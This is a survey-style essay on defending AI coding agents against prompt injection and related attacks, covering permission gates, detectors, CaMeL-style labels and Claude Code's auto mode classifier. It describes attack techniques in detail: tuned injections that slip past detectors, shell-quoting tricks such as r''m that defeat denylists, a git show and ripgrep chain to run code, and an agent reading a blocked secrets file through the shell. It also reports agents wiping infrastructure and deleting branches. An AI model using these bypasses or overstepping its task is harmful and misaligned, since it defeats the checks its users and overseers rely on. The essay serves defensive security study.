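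Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using. He proposes capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

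An agent that reads the false Sentry report is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the developer's authority, but a stranger's text influences what it does. Hardy's remedy only partly applies. The compiler's code always distinguished writing statistics from writing debugging output, whereas a model that follows an injected instruction has mistaken the stranger's request for part of the user's task, so asking it to choose the right authority would not help much.

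David C relays a rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule does not depend on the model's choice. Under a strict version, an agent that had read a public error report could do only what a member of the public could do. This would stop the Sentry attack but also stop the agent from fixing the bug.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, make a related argument about both prompt injection and tool poisoning. They trace the two attacks to permissions that stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it reads. Before allowing an action, they would compare trust with risk:

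(T_B × T_I) / R_P ≥ θ

T_B is trust in the information the agent has taken in, T_I is trust in its plan, R_P is the potential damage from the action, and θ is a safety threshold. An action with a high ratio runs automatically, one in the middle range needs the user's approval, and the system blocks the rest. An agent that had just read a stranger's error report would have a low T_B, so it might need approval for a shell command it could otherwise run automatically. The comparison is reliable only if the trust and risk scores are accurate. T_I also can't be scored for a hook that runs without the model, because there is no plan to assess.

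Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. Anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, and a malicious program can use that authority against them. Such a program does what its author wrote it to do, so it is not confused. Malicious hooks, malicious install scripts and the hostile programs in a planted environment are all Trojan horses in this sense.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

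Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a more practical account of data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He says it becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the content that get the agent to fetch the data and send it out. In one attack, GitHub's MCP server supplied all three conditions. It could read public issues written by an attacker, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

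Willison advises users to avoid the combination because no filter reliably catches every injection. In a comment on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests, Willison (2026) calls external communication by far the easiest of the three to restrict. However, Software Mansion's *Security*, a guide to using coding agents, notes that a coding agent usually needs private data to do its job, and that information can leave through links, replies and calls to compromised tools. Restricting the network is useful, but an agent with many connected services may have other ways to send data out.

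The trifecta covers only theft, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An injected agent can delete a database without sending anything to the attacker. NVIDIA's attack on Codex worked without internet access because the harm was a delay added to the program. Removing an agent's external communication would not prevent either kind of harm.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to destruction and sabotage. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

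- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent has B and C. It can work on production systems, so Meta would filter everything it reads by author. A web research agent has A and C, and runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing external communication before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web could still be in the context after the switch. Blocking communication would prevent data theft, but preventing damage would also require removing the agent's ability to change those systems.

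Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter much. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but someone still has to decide what counts as sensitive. A developer's project probably does, because other people may run its code. If so, an ordinary coding agent that reads outside material and edits the project has all three properties and needs supervision.

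The confused deputy, the trifecta and the Rule of Two all leave out code that runs at install time. Suppose an agent reads only text from trusted colleagues, so it has only properties B and C and satisfies Meta's rule. Its user then installs a plugin, which uploads the user's keys before the model does anything. The rule could cover this case by counting the plugin as an untrustworthy input, but filtering the model's context still wouldn't stop the plugin's code.

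Restrictions on B and C carry over better if they apply to every program, not just the model's tools. If a machine contains no keys, neither an injected agent nor a malicious plugin can steal keys from it. But removing the agent's email tool does not stop a plugin from opening its own network connection. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, such as giving each program the fewest privileges it needs, and those principles are still needed to defend against direct execution.

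### Harm without an attacker

An agent can cause much of the same damage when nobody is attacking it. Software Mansion cites a March 2026 account by Alexey Grigorev, whose agent wiped his production infrastructure by running a command in Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems. Anthropic describes agents that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes the incidents it describes to overeager agents, so better protection from hostile text would not have prevented them.

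Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is used only for testing. Prompt injection can redirect the agent. Finally, the model can be misaligned and pursue its own goal, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Anthropic concludes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action."

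This argument is strong when the harm is visible in the action the model proposes. An agent should not send environment variables to an unknown address, whatever led it to try, so a permission gate can block the action without working out whether an attacker was involved. Anthropic also withholds tool outputs from its classifier, so an instruction in a web page cannot influence the classifier directly.

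The gate's decision still has to depend on what the user wanted, because the task may be to delete old branches. The gate also has to cover every way of performing a forbidden action. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an injection against Google's coding tool Antigravity, which by default would not open files on the project's ignore list. As Willison recounts, the model could not open a file of secrets with the usual tools, so it read the file with a shell command.

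Direct execution can bypass a gate on the agent's actions because the agent may not propose any action to block. Anthropic's claim is about dangerous actions by an agent, so direct execution does not disprove it. But the gate cannot protect the user from every program that comes with the agent's setup.

Package installation is less clear-cut because the model proposes the installation, but the command does not contain the code that the package will run. By default, Anthropic exempts packages already listed in the project's manifest, the file that declares its dependencies. This is reasonable for a developer's own project, but in a repository from a stranger, the manifest is also the stranger's work. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review them through version control. This second exemption would cover a change such as the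 delay in NVIDIA's demonstration.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to look beyond a command's name. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's text, which appears in the agent's earlier tool call. But the text of a script that arrives with a downloaded repository appears only in tool outputs, if the agent reads it at all, and the classifier does not receive those. Withholding tool outputs protects the classifier from injected instructions, but it also removes the evidence that a planted program is dangerous.

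Willison raised a similar difficulty in August 2026. He imagined a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and steals all the data it can reach. Willison was not sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A gate could refuse every unfamiliar program, but the agent could not then set up many legitimate projects. If the gate allows the helper to start, how much the helper can steal depends on which files and network addresses its process can reach.

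## Input isolation: keeping untrusted content from acting as instructions

Input isolation acts on untrusted content before it can influence the model's choice of action, whereas a permission gate checks the action after the model has chosen it. The mildest version puts markers around a web page's text before the model reads it, and the strictest keeps the page away from the model that chooses the actions. Stricter versions stop more injections, but the agent also tends to complete fewer of its ordinary tasks.

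The harness has to isolate untrusted content because the services that deliver it often don't. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 177 tools across 20 widely used MCP servers. They found 132 tools that pass outside data to the model without cleaning it, and confirmed 95 as vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

### Marking text and ranking its sources

In a method called spotlighting, the harness wraps each tool output in delimiters that mark where outside text begins and ends, and the system prompt includes a rule never to follow instructions between them. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. With both methods, the model still reads the attacker's text, and the defence depends on the model ignoring any instructions there, which it may not do.

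Instruction-hierarchy training aims to make models give priority to messages from more privileged sources (Wallace et al., 2024). The roles that Codex attaches to its context depend on this kind of training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign apply a similar idea to outside data, using models trained to follow the user's request and disregard any instructions in the accompanying data.

These methods looked strong until researchers tuned attacks against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed an injection, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better injection. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break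 the defences by hand.

Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as banking and travel planning, and hides injections in the data it reads. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, while the tuned attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. One injection that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because obeying the injection looks like part of carrying it out.

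Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power for their attacks, so their results show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often a typical injection works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that needs much less computation. A language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds, with only the number of successes as feedback. The model has no information about which defence the agent has or what the user will ask, so one injection has to work across many requests.

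In an agent running GPT-4o-mini, spotlighting lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 52.4% to 46.8%. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the rate was 8.7% without spotlighting and 5.4% with it, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 1.8% either way. The choice of model made far more difference than spotlighting did. Better training probably explains much of this, but that training may be narrower than it looks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that developers have trained many recent models on the best-known attack wording. The result for Meta SecAlign also shows that a low success rate for one attacker can be a poor guide to the rate for the next.

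### Detectors that scan content on entry

A detector examines outside text before the model reads it. Most of the detectors in these studies are small language models trained to tell injections from harmless text. In the setup Ma and colleagues used, the detector scores each sentence and removes the suspicious ones before passing the rest to the agent. DataFilter, by contrast, is a full-sized language model that reads the user's request along with the outside text and returns the text without any instructions it classifies as injected.

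The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 AgentDojo tasks, which the researchers combined with different injections to make 389 attack cases.

| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
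| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required each adaptive injection to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

PIGuard's two rates differ so much because the adaptive attack did not have to look like an attack. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had tampered with. The fixed attack inserted a message, supposedly from the user, telling the AI assistant to make another payment first. PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adaptive attack rewrote the bill as a plausible invoice, with the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment details had changed. None of its sentences read as an instruction to an AI. PIGuard let the whole bill through, and the agent paid the attacker.

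With more computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores, Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates above 90% against ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. A stricter detector could catch more of these injections, but it would also reject many real invoices. In the table, PIGuard already reduces completed tasks by about a third.

Chang and colleagues note that an agent may understand a language or encoding that the detector cannot, and an attacker can exploit this gap. They also describe attacks split across several sources. For example, instructions on one web page direct a coding agent to start a local server for its workspace files and then visit a second page, which contains instructions to open that server to the public internet. A detector that checks each page separately may not recognise the combination as theft.

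MELON, another defence, looks for an injection's effects instead of its wording. It runs the agent once normally, and again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked. With full knowledge, they reached 95% by adding an instruction to ignore the injection when summarising a file, so the malicious call appeared only in the normal run.

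Even a detector that catches an injection can help an attacker disrupt the agent's work. When PromptGuard 2 found an injection in the AgentDyn tests, it discarded the whole tool output, including any information the agent needed. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 60% of its tasks without an attack and 20.8% under attack. Someone who only wanted to stop an agent from reading a document could add an obvious injection to it.

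Developers could retrain a detector on the injections that got past it, but an attacker could then run the same search against the new version. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic uses one such detector, an input probe, as one part of Claude Code's auto mode.

### Separating the planner from the reader

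With marks and detectors, one model still reads the untrusted text and chooses the actions. The dual-LLM pattern splits these jobs between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The reader extracts whatever the planner needs from a document and has no access to tools. The harness stores the reader's answer under a name, such as `payee`, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing its value.

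CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this pattern. Its planner turns the user's request into a program, and the system checks where each value came from before the program passes it to a tool. The bill from the PIGuard test shows how this works. The user's request was to pay the bill in the file `bill-december-2023.txt`. A simplified version of the planner's program might look like this:

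```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payee, amount = reader("Find the account to pay and the amount due", bill)
send_money(recipient=payee, amount=amount)
```

The planner writes these lines before anyone opens the bill. Suppose the bill contains the fixed attack, the false message demanding another payment. The message may well fool the reader, but the reader has no access to the payment tool and the program contains only one payment, so the message cannot add a second. The agent does not need to recognise the attack, because the separation protects it however persuasive the message is.

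The invoice attack can succeed without adding any steps to the program. The program is supposed to find an account in the bill and send money to it, and the attacker has supplied that account. The reader extracts the account correctly, the planner passes it along without seeing it, and the money goes to the attacker. Separating the models protects the list of steps but not the values those steps use.

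### Labels that follow the data

To protect the values as well, CaMeL tracks their sources. Information-flow labels record which sources could have influenced a value. If a program computes a value y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the usual rule is that y inherits all their labels:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

In the example, the labels would be:

| Value | How the program gets it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
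| File name | From the user's request | {user} |
| `bill` | By opening the file with that name | {user, bill} |
| `payee` | From the reader, which read `bill` | {user, bill} |
| `amount` | From the reader, which read `bill` | {user, bill} |

Each tool also has a policy. Suppose the policy for `send_money` accepts a recipient only if no source other than the user has influenced it:

L(recipient) ⊆ {user}

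The label on `payee` includes the bill, so the system refuses the transfer. The check doesn't depend on the bill's wording, so an attacker cannot get their account past it by rewriting the bill. But an honest bill would produce the same labels, so the system would refuse to pay that too. The user could solve this by supplying the account number in the request or confirming it when the agent asks, but would then be doing part of the agent's job.

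The labels are therefore only as useful as their policies. A looser policy might allow payments to any account the user has paid before, which would let regular bills through and still block a payment to a new account supplied by a stranger. Someone has to write these policies for each tool and decide which sources to trust.

ROPE, a 2026 system, checks the most sensitive inputs to a tool, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if any of them came from untrusted content. With ROPE, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini completed 66.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 77.2% without it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 1.8% of the time. These results are good, but four of the six people who built AutoDojo also worked on ROPE.

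Labels are harder to maintain when a model has mixed its sources. *APEX* (2026) points out that labels can be lost or diluted as a model's reasoning transforms the values they are attached to. If a model reads ten documents and then writes a command, the command doesn't show which document suggested which part. Giving the command all ten labels is safe but may make it unusable.

The APEX system tries to avoid following the data at all. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted source of each input. When the agent proposes an action, APEX tries to derive the same inputs from the contract and its records of earlier tool calls, and refuses the action if it can't. For example, if an injection causes the agent to copy a stranger into an email, APEX refuses the action because that recipient isn't in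 the contract.

APEX also replaces some untrusted text with random tokens. If a token turns up in a proposed action, the text must have reached the action by a route the user did not authorise. In its developers' tests on six benchmarks, attacks succeeded 0.56% of the time on one and never on the other five. But the protection depends on the contract describing the user's wishes correctly, and it covers only actions that go through tools registered with APEX. It also cannot help when the user has authorised the use of text an attacker controls, as when an agent drafts a reply from an email thread.

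### The cost in completed tasks

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or other designs that restrict what the agent can do. Ma and colleagues did, and CaMeL was the most effective defence they tested. These are their results on the 57 AgentDojo tasks, with completion rates measured when there was no attack:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Success of adaptive attack with CaMeL |
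| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on the model and the expected attacker. For GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL eliminated attacks that otherwise succeeded about half the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced the attack success rate from 1.8% to 0.5% but lowered the task completion rate by about 30 percentage points. A Haiku user who expects only attacks like AutoDojo's might reasonably decide against CaMeL. Someone expecting a stronger attacker has a better reason to use it, because its protection does not rely on the model's own resistance to injected instructions.

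AgentDojo may also be too easy for defences that plan in advance. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page for the user to log in first. An agent that ignores all outside instructions cannot finish these tasks.

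CaMeL let no attack succeed on AgentDyn, but it also completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, three of these models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to complete tasks to its fixed program, which cannot adapt to what the agent finds. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies for each set of tasks, so a version with those policies might complete some of them.

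Detectors also performed poorly. ProtectAI reduced completion to 0–1.7% and PIGuard to 3.3–11.7%, because neither could reliably distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

DRIFT is designed to keep some of the benefits of advance planning without fixing every step. It makes a plan from the user's request, and a second model then judges whether departures from the plan are acceptable. With the three stronger models, DRIFT completed between 30% and 37% of the AgentDyn tasks. But an attacker can try to manipulate the second model. On AgentDojo, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against DRIFT with GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%, which is still low.

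The AgentDyn results probably overstate how much the defences would hinder a user who is present. The researchers instructed the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed. In practice, a user could approve some of the steps that a defence refuses, so those refusals would interrupt tasks instead of making them fail.

### Why coding agents are a hard case

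A developer who asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project usually expects it to follow the README. The planner cannot write the program in advance, because the README contains the steps. Reading the README would expose the planner to untrusted text. If the reader extracts the commands and the planner runs them unseen, a stranger has effectively written part of the program. The harness could treat the README as data and ignore its instructions, but then the agent could not do what the developer asked.

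Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more of the decision to outside content. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies the action and every detail, such as a new address to put on an account. In the second, the user specifies the action but leaves a detail to a document, as with the bill. In the third, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

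With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on the most open ones, though the second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 attack cases. AgentDyn's GitHub tasks show a similar pattern. Across all the defences and attacks tested, the highest success rate was 25.4% on fully specified tasks and 77.8% on open ones. Requests such as "fix the unresolved Sentry issues" and "get this project running" resemble the open tasks. A developer can make them safer by being more specific, but an agent is less useful to a developer who already knows every step.

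Access to a shell makes labels less precise. CaMeL can check a payment because `send_money` has a separate input for the recipient, but a shell tool may take the whole command as a single input. A system that tracks labels from outside the program cannot detect which files affected the output of a command such as `npm test`. To be safe, it has to label the output with every source the program could have read, including files a stranger wrote.

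The labels then spread. The agent edits a source file in response to the test output, so the file inherits the output's label, and the next test run passes it on. After a few rounds, nearly everything in the project is labelled untrusted. A policy that kept untrusted values out of commands would stop the agent from working, while one that allowed them would also allow many injections. More precise labels would require tracking data inside every program the agent runs.

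ROPE's results on the GitHub tasks suggest that labels can work well when an agent uses more specialised tools. With ROPE, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 60% of these tasks, compared with 65% without it, and none of the adaptive attacks succeeded. But AgentDyn's tools handle particular operations on repositories, files and email, so these results do not show that ROPE would work as well with an unrestricted shell.

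### Attacks that isolation misses

A harness can't treat a skill's text purely as data, because the skill works only if the agent follows that text as instructions. But trusting the text lets a malicious skill misdirect the agent. Tool descriptions pose the same problem to a lesser extent, because an agent needs to know what a tool does and when to use it. A planner shielded from all web pages may still read the descriptions of the tools it can call, so tool poisoning could reach it before it writes the program.

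Labels can help with some of these attacks because they let a harness restrict part of a description without disabling all of it. In one of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, a poisoned description contained an instruction to use a different tool to send secrets to the attacker's address. A harness could let the description explain its own tool but refuse to send data to any address the description supplied. This would not help if the attacker's tool took the secrets as an input, since the data would go to a server the user had chosen to install.

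*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li et al., 2026) provides some evidence that poisoned skills are harder to stop than ordinary injections. Its defence, HARD, restricts what the model reads and checks what it does, and a language model revises both the restrictions and the checks after each failure. In tests with fixed attacks, indirect prompt injection succeeded 1.0% of the time and poisoned skills 10.2%. The two groups used different attacks, so the gap may partly reflect how difficult each set was.

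Untrusted text can also lose its label when an agent saves it to memory, unless the harness stores the label with the text and restores it in later sessions. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what an agent can write to memory, in addition to using labels to restrict what untrusted text can do.

Input isolation does not protect against direct execution, because the attacker's code can run without passing through the model's context. The upload command in Datadog's altered Clawsights skill is one example.

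A planted environment puts text in the context, but the 0DIN attack showed that this text may contain nothing a detector should remove. A strict policy on labels could block 0DIN's initialisation command because the command's name came from the project's own files. It would also block the same command from a harmless project, so the developer would have to decide without any sign of whether the project was malicious.

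Even that policy can miss an attack that passes through the computer's settings. In Wu and colleagues' Git example, a setup step in the README makes a later commit run the attacker's hook. If the developer approves the setup step and later asks the agent to commit its work, the commit command comes directly from the developer's request, so the harness doesn't label it as untrusted. To connect the hook to the README, the harness would have to label Git's settings as well as the values in the agent's context, and treat those settings as inputs to `git commit`.

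## Permissioning: who or what approves an action

An injection that gets past input isolation still has to make the agent request an action, and the harness can refuse the request. The decision can come from a written rule, a person or a classifier (a second model that evaluates the requested action). Many harnesses combine these. Claude Code applies fixed rules first, then sends requests the rules don't decide to the user or a classifier, depending on the mode.

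### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

The simplest rule is a list. An allowlist contains commands that may run without approval, and a denylist contains commands that may not. The harness compares the text of each proposed command with the patterns on the list.

An allowlist is only as safe as the most powerful option of any command on it. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) shows how security researchers ran their own code (remote code execution, or RCE) using commands that an agent treated as safe. They created a file with `git show`, which displays earlier changes to a project but can also write chosen text to a file. They then executed the file's contents with the search tool ripgrep, which can pass each file to a second program before searching it.

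Denylists have a different weakness, because the shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any nested commands. A guard that checks for `rm`, the command for deleting files, will miss `r''m`, but the shell removes the empty quotes and runs `rm`. An attacker can also encode a command and have the shell decode it, or use another program with the same effect. For instance, the search program `find` has an option that deletes whatever it finds.

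*GuardFall*, a May 2026 survey of eleven popular open-source agents by the security company Adversa AI, tested such tricks. All 16 cases tried against opencode got past its guard, and 22 of 23 got past Goose's. A guard with thirty patterns failed at the same rate as one with three.

Adversa's monthly digest, *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026), summarises the survey as finding that shell quoting defeats pattern-based guards in 10 of 11 agents. In the survey itself, only five of those ten had a guard that quoting could fully or partly defeat. Three of those matched patterns against the raw text. Two first split the command into words as the shell would, which stops `r''m` but not `find`. The other five relied on the user's approval or on a container. Adversa counted them as failures because users can switch that protection off and often do, which is a fair criticism but not evidence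 about quoting.

An attack on these agents also works only if the model issues the harmful command and the harness runs it without asking for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Adversa used in its live tests, refused a direct request to delete files but issued the same kind of command when the command appeared to be part of routine work.

One of the live attacks used a planted environment and did not depend on quoting. In it, a contributor proposes a change to a project's Makefile, a file of named build steps, so that the `test` step also deletes the user's cloud credentials. The agent Plandex read the Makefile and requested `make test`, and its harness ran the command. The requested command did not include the deletion, so even a perfect denylist of dangerous commands would not have caught it.

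The eleventh agent, Continue, had the best guard. It splits a command as the shell would, examines nested commands, and asks the user when the command contains a variable or sends its output to an interpreter such as Python. It also blocks a fixed list of destructive commands. Much of the protection depended on the user's approval. In the default editor mode, none of 21 bypass cases ran without the user's permission. In the command-line version with automatic execution on, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, because that version doesn't stop for commands the guard marks as needing approval.

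### Rules that the agent or the project can change

A rule offers little protection if the agent can rewrite it. For example, a flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) let an injection turn on automatic approval.

A downloaded project could make the same change without involving the model. Adversa describes a configuration file for the agent Aider that turns on automatic testing and sets the test command. If a repository contains this file, the attacker's command runs after the first edit the user accepts, even though the user never chose automatic execution.

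Claude Code does not let a project, which may come from a stranger, choose its riskier modes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot start a session in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. If the file requests the mode that skips permission checks, the session starts in manual mode. The user can still select either mode.

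### Rules written for one task

A list that applies to every task has to allow whatever any task might need. Policy languages let a developer write narrower rules. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AgentSpec, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever the agent calls the shell, check whether the command would publish code and, if so, ask the user for approval. But an expert has to write the rules for each deployment.

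Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard gets most of its rules from the user's request. Before the agent calls any tool, its model lists the commands, files and network addresses the task should need. The user reviews and can edit this list. ClawGuard then adds permanent rules that the list cannot override, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. Since the model writes the list before it reads any outside content, a web page cannot influence what the list contains.

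When the agent proposes an action a, ClawGuard extracts the relevant parts x₁ to xₙ, such as the command, the file path and the destination, and compares each with the lists:

- V(a) = block, if any xᵢ matches a forbidden pattern.
- V(a) = ask, if no xᵢ is forbidden but at least one matches no allowed pattern.
- V(a) = allow, otherwise.

In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent to summarise three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules allow the agent to fetch from the blog and write to that folder, but forbid shell commands. One post instructs the agent to send the user's SSH key to an outside address. If the model obeys, ClawGuard blocks the command for two separate reasons: it uses the shell, and it opens the folder that holds SSH keys. The agent then finishes the summary without asking the user anything.

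The same check applies to whatever led the model to propose the action, so Zhao and colleagues tested it on attacks through web content, MCP servers and skills. These are the average attack success rates across five models:

| Where the attack came from | Benchmark | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages and other content | AgentDojo | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| MCP servers | MCPTox | 37.9% | 10.5% |
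| MCP servers | MCP Security Bench | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| Skills | Skill-Inject | 34.3% | 8.3% |

This is good evidence that one gate can reduce several kinds of model-mediated attack, and the reduction was largest where the models' own resistance was weakest. But the attacks were fixed sets from published benchmarks, and no attacker had tuned them against ClawGuard. The researchers also had the system refuse every action that would normally go to the user for approval, so the figures show how ClawGuard performs when the user rejects every request, which real users rarely do.

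ClawGuard can also refuse every uncertain action without greatly reducing an agent's performance. On ordinary tasks without attacks, agents kept 87.4% of their original performance under this policy, and 95.1% when the user could approve up to three uncertain actions per task. Performance fell least on tasks in real code projects, where agents kept 94.9% and 98.8%. These tasks mostly need a few local operations that a model can predict from the request.

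The attacks that remained often did not require a forbidden action. One malicious skill for reviewing websites contained an instruction to give high scores to environmentally friendly companies. The agent used only the tools it was supposed to use, and the harm was in the review it wrote. Weaker models also wrote less precise rules, so their gates let more attacks through. On suspicious skills from a public marketplace, ClawGuard raised the weakest model's rate of preventing attempts to gain extra privileges from 11% to 66%, which still left about a third of them.

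### How closely people look

Users know what they wanted and can notice things no rule anticipated, but when asked to approve an agent's actions, they approve almost everything. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% that August. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

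Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode. The published counts give this breakdown:

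| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue.

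The study probably somewhat understates people's ability to catch these commands, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed and paid for the study while preparing to replace approval prompts with auto mode. But even if developers caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of these commands.

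Many users have stopped reviewing commands. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the harness not to ask again about shell commands. Without a classifier, these users' agents would often run commands unchecked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

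### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and the handbook reports that a later release extended this to every plan. It sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, except for rules broad enough to permit almost any code. Auto mode suspends those, because otherwise a rule that allows every Python command would let an attacker's Python script skip the classifier.
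2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of subagents, which are further agents that handle part of the task.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it reads the session so far and answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs for only a minority of them.

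When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the session if no user is present. These limits prevent an agent from trying variations until one gets through.

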